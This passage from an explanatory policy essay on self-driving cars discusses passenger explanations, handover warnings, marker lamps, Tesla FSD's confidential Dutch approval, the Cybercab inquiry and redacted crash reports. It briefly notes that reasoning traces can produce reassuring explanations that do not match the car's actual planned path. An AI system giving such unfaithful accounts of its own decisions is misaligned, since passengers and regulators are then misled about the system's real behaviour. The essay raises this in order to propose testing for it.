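Most of these experiments can't show whether explanations made trust more accurate, because they didn't compare a car that deserved trust with one that didn't. Du and Kim and their colleagues found higher trust with explanations. Omeiza and colleagues came closest to testing accuracy by varying how often the car's perception failed. It seems sensible to grow anxious about a car that keeps misidentifying things, but they measured how people felt and didn't test whether people could predict the car's mistakes.

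Kaufman's result is harder to judge. If a separate program wrote the faulty explanations, passengers were wrong to think less of the driving. If the explanations came from the same mistaken perception the car used to plan its path, passengers were right to worry and had only been lucky so far. A passenger can't tell which is the case.

Motional's tests of CW-Net are better evidence of accuracy, because the display corrected safety drivers' false beliefs about the traffic cone and the cyclist. But there were only a few such episodes, and safety drivers know far more about these cars than ordinary passengers do.

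A robotaxi company has an obvious reason to prefer explanations that soothe passengers. Reasoning traces make such explanations easy to produce, even when the traces don't match the car's planned path. A regulator that required explanations for passengers could also require the developer to test them on a deliberately faulty version of the car and report how far passengers' trust fell.

### When someone may have to take over

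A passenger in a robotaxi without a steering wheel can't take over, so an alarming display helps only if the passenger can ask the car to pull over or call staff. A Level 3 car, however, may prompt its driver to take control. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Hurdles in China & Secrecy in Europe* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that China's new standard would require such systems to give drivers at least 10 seconds to do so before a potential accident. If someone steps out from behind a van, the car has only a second or two to react, so it has to handle that emergency by itself.

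Handing over control can also go wrong partway through. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group asked the UN drafting group to require signals that use more than one sense and continue until the handover ends, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their proposals. The warnings would escalate if the driver didn't respond, and a car that called off the handover would have to promptly tell the driver that it had done so and why. This duty to explain is easy to meet, because a reason such as "You were not ready to take over" comes from the driver-monitoring system, and the car can display it without anyone knowing how the driving network works.

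### What people say they want to know

In October 2026, Japan proposed a marker lamp that would light up when a car is driving itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's supporting survey covered Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, and about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a car was being driven automatically or manually.

The lamp would be compulsory at the front and rear and optional on the sides. It would shine continuously, except that the lamp on one side would switch off while the turn signal on that side was flashing. Japan hopes the lamp will improve social acceptance and help with traffic management and enforcement. For example, a police officer could see whether a person looking at a phone behind the wheel was supposed to be driving.

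A British survey of about 4,800 people, published in 2022 by Jack Stilgoe's team at University College London, found even stronger support, with 87% agreeing that it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself. Only 44% of the experts who answered the same question agreed. One reason for doubt is that people might step or drive in front of a marked car because they know it will probably yield.

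The lamp also wouldn't show whether the car has detected the pedestrian by the van, which matters most to that pedestrian. A pedestrian who took the lamp to mean "this car is watching out for you" would be worse off than one with no information.

Fewer surveys ask whether people want to understand the technology. In a 2020 American poll for Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry-backed group, 60% of 1,200 adults said they would trust self-driving cars more if they better understood how the cars worked, and 58% said a ride in one would increase their trust. The first result shows some interest in explanations, but people are poor at predicting what would change their minds, and the question doesn't distinguish between an explanation of one car's decision and general information about the technology.

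### The Dutch approval

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. FSD (Supervised), which in Europe is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, is a driver-assistance system. But the dispute over its approval also matters for driverless cars, because European authorities will review the safety evidence for those too.

In August, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, that RDW had declined to tell the public how it evaluated Tesla's system or why it concluded that the system was safe. RDW told them that releasing such details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails they obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed RDW for secrecy since late 2024.

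In April 2025, Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). CleanTechnica reports that a Tesla representative refused to proceed without that assurance. RDW says it decided to protect the company's secrets independently of Tesla's request. Authorities in six other European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release their information, some of which came from RDW.

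European experts in vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much "under the guise of trade secrets". EU law partly supports them. A 2016 directive protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tesla's training methods could easily qualify. RDW's choice of test roads and the pass mark it applied seem much less likely to be Tesla's secrets. The commercial value of keeping a bad test result secret is a reason to publish it.

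Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, also thinks publication would serve the public interest. RDW's general manager had taken a different view in an April interview, quoted in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026): "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively."

### What RDW did publish

RDW has made some of its assessment public. In June, after questions in the Dutch parliament, it published its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW staff carried out over 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. They also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe to data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and Tesla must now report on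 the system monthly instead of yearly.

These figures show that RDW did a lot of work, but they include no results. A reader can't find out what counted as passing a test run, how many runs the car failed, or whether any of them involved a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system since its approval "without any relevant incidents". It didn't define "relevant", so the public can't tell whether a minor collision would count. The distance is also far too short to show how the system affects the risk of death. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so they would probably cause none.

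In its April statement, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver continuously. By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe". Both claims may be true, but they require different evidence, and RDW has not published its comparison or its reason for changing the wording.

Publishing the method would matter because such comparisons can easily go wrong. Tesla sent European regulators a study comparing its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary Tesla owners, so the drivers differed as well as the software. The FSD sample was also too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted things like honking and hard braking instead. Seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the study for Reuters found no evidence in it that FSD prevents fatal crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving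 Tech* (2026).

RDW says it didn't rely on Tesla's published safety statistics, and its own comparison may well have been better. But outsiders can't check whether it also compared professional drivers with ordinary ones. They have particular reason to ask, because the emails show that Tesla repeatedly tried to scale back RDW's examination and, with some success, to set its terms. RDW calls such contact with manufacturers routine and says its assessments are objective and independent. Five experts on regulating self-driving vehicles read the correspondence and had doubts about RDW's impartiality.

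### Who depends on the sealed file

The secrecy also affects people outside the Netherlands. By October, seven other EU countries had approved the system nationally, and other countries' regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote on EU-wide approval. Approval requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

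The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, has tried to get the evidence made public. Six days after the approval, it sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Among other things, it asked whether RDW had tested the system at night, how accurately the system detects a phone in a driver's hand, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely on the system too much over months of use. RDW could answer these questions without explaining the neural network.

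ETSC also objects to the way the EU decides. Representatives of the member states discuss the approval in private, so outside groups have no formal chance to see the evidence or respond to it. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) points out that a yes vote would also oblige the European Commission to start adapting the general rules. A confidential review of one company's product could therefore shape the law for every company.

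Much of what the public knows about officials' doubts comes from emails that Reuters obtained through public-records requests. In them, a Swedish official was surprised that Tesla let its assisted-driving system exceed speed limits, and a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads. A Danish official praised how well the system handled rush hour in Copenhagen. France said in the summer that it would oppose approval because of speeding and weak driver monitoring, but it now plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). RDW has since approved changes to the system. Without before-and-after test results, French drivers can't check whether those changes addressed their government's objections.

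Outsiders can do some testing. The Danish motoring association FDM found what it called a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026). But an outside group would need years to match 1,000 test runs, and it can't test for monitoring failures across 40,000 cars.

### Confidential answers about the Cybercab

Under American law, companies show regulators less of the evidence before launch and can keep what they hand over afterwards out of public view. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, met the federal safety standards, and NHTSA began asking how on the day the car launched (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

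On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. One concerned the brake standard, which still requires a foot control for the brakes. Others covered the mirrors, turn signals that normally cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got about four. Its public reply, due by 30 October, said only that "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

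NHTSA has Tesla's full answers, so the company hasn't avoided scrutiny, but the claim that every word is confidential is hard to believe. Anyone who sits in a Cybercab can see that it has no brake pedal, and an argument about why that complies with a public standard is a legal one that reveals little about Tesla's engineering. Tesla certified the car itself, while Zoox applied for an exemption for its own car without pedals. NHTSA publishes exemption applications and invites comments on them, so the public learned more about Zoox than about Tesla.

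### Redacted crash reports

NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies must send it, but companies can ask the agency to withhold parts as confidential business information. Popa describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla was stopped in a live freeway lane when another vehicle hit it. In both reports, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but blacked out the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the system's operating area.

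Each missing field prevents a different check. The narrative might show whether the car stopped because of an obstacle, a fault, or an unresponsive driver. The software version would let researchers see whether similar crashes stopped after an update. The operating-area field would show whether the system was in use somewhere it wasn't designed to operate.

Other companies' reports show how useful this information is. Teoh and colleagues were able to compare Waymo with human drivers partly because they could read its accounts of individual crashes, and Jang also used crash descriptions. Neither study could have covered those crashes in the same way if the narratives had been blacked out. In a letter prompted by a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office told NHTSA that Tesla's misleading safety statistics had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data.

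### Reasons for secrecy, and what could still be public

Companies and authorities have some good reasons to keep safety evidence confidential.

Developers most often cite competition as their reason for not publishing their full test files. A developer may spend years finding out which rare scenes cause trouble, and a rival who read the file could save much of that effort. Engineers may also write less frankly about their car's weaknesses if they expect every document to reach the newspapers, and the authority would then learn less.

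A published summary would address most of this concern. The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report for each medicine it evaluates, after removing commercially confidential information. RDW could do the same for a driving system by publishing the kinds of test, the pass marks, the results and the weaknesses it found, without revealing how the company trained its network. To protect frank reporting, authorities could keep voluntary near-miss reports confidential and publish only the patterns in them. NASA has long run a reporting scheme for pilots that removes names from reports before releasing them.

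Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold raw data. Video from a self-driving car shows faces, number plates and sometimes people dying. Removing names isn't enough, since journalists at Electrek matched both redacted Tesla reports to known crashes. Authorities can give accredited researchers access to such material in a secure facility and check what they take out. SHRP2, the American study of human drivers, handles its identifying video this way.

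A detailed description of a security weakness could help someone exploit it. If a certain pattern on a jacket made the car fail to detect pedestrians, publishing the pattern before a repair would be reckless. The software industry commonly handles this by telling the maker first and the public later. A developer could report such a fault to the authority immediately, then publish it once every car had been repaired or a fixed deadline had passed, whichever came first. Without the deadline, a company could keep a fault secret by never fixing it.

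The remaining argument is that people misread raw figures. A company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles looks worse than one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, although its crash rate is one-fifth as high. The remedy is to publish miles alongside crashes, as IIHS recommends and Waymo already does.

Secrecy doesn't keep people from misreading safety data, because companies can still publish the figures that suit them. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla compared its own cars' rate of crashes that set off an airbag with a national rate that included much milder crashes. Based on Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, a car as safe as those drivers would look 2.3 times as safe if a company compared its airbag crashes with their injury crashes. ETSC's spokesman suggested that Tesla give its data to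 a university for independent checking.

For the scene with the van, these forms of disclosure could fit together like this:

| Evidence | The public | Accredited researchers | The authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test conditions, pass mark, number of runs and number of collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles, crashes and software versions, by month and city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video of real near misses with pedestrians | No | In a secure facility | Yes |
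| A fault that someone could exploit | After the repair or a deadline | After the repair or a deadline | Immediately |
| Training data and the network's internal numbers | No | No | On request |

Authorities would also need to share what they learn after a crash. ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. On 1 July, RDW told a meeting of officials that if something happened in a country that had adopted its approval, it would discuss it with that country's authorities, but it did not promise to tell the public. The Cruise case shows the risk of relying on private conversations.

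None of this disclosure requires an interpretable model. RDW already has its test results, and Tesla already knows which software version each car was running, even though nobody can follow how the network reaches its decisions. An interpretable model wouldn't guarantee disclosure either, because a developer whose planner used only readable rules could still mark the whole file confidential.
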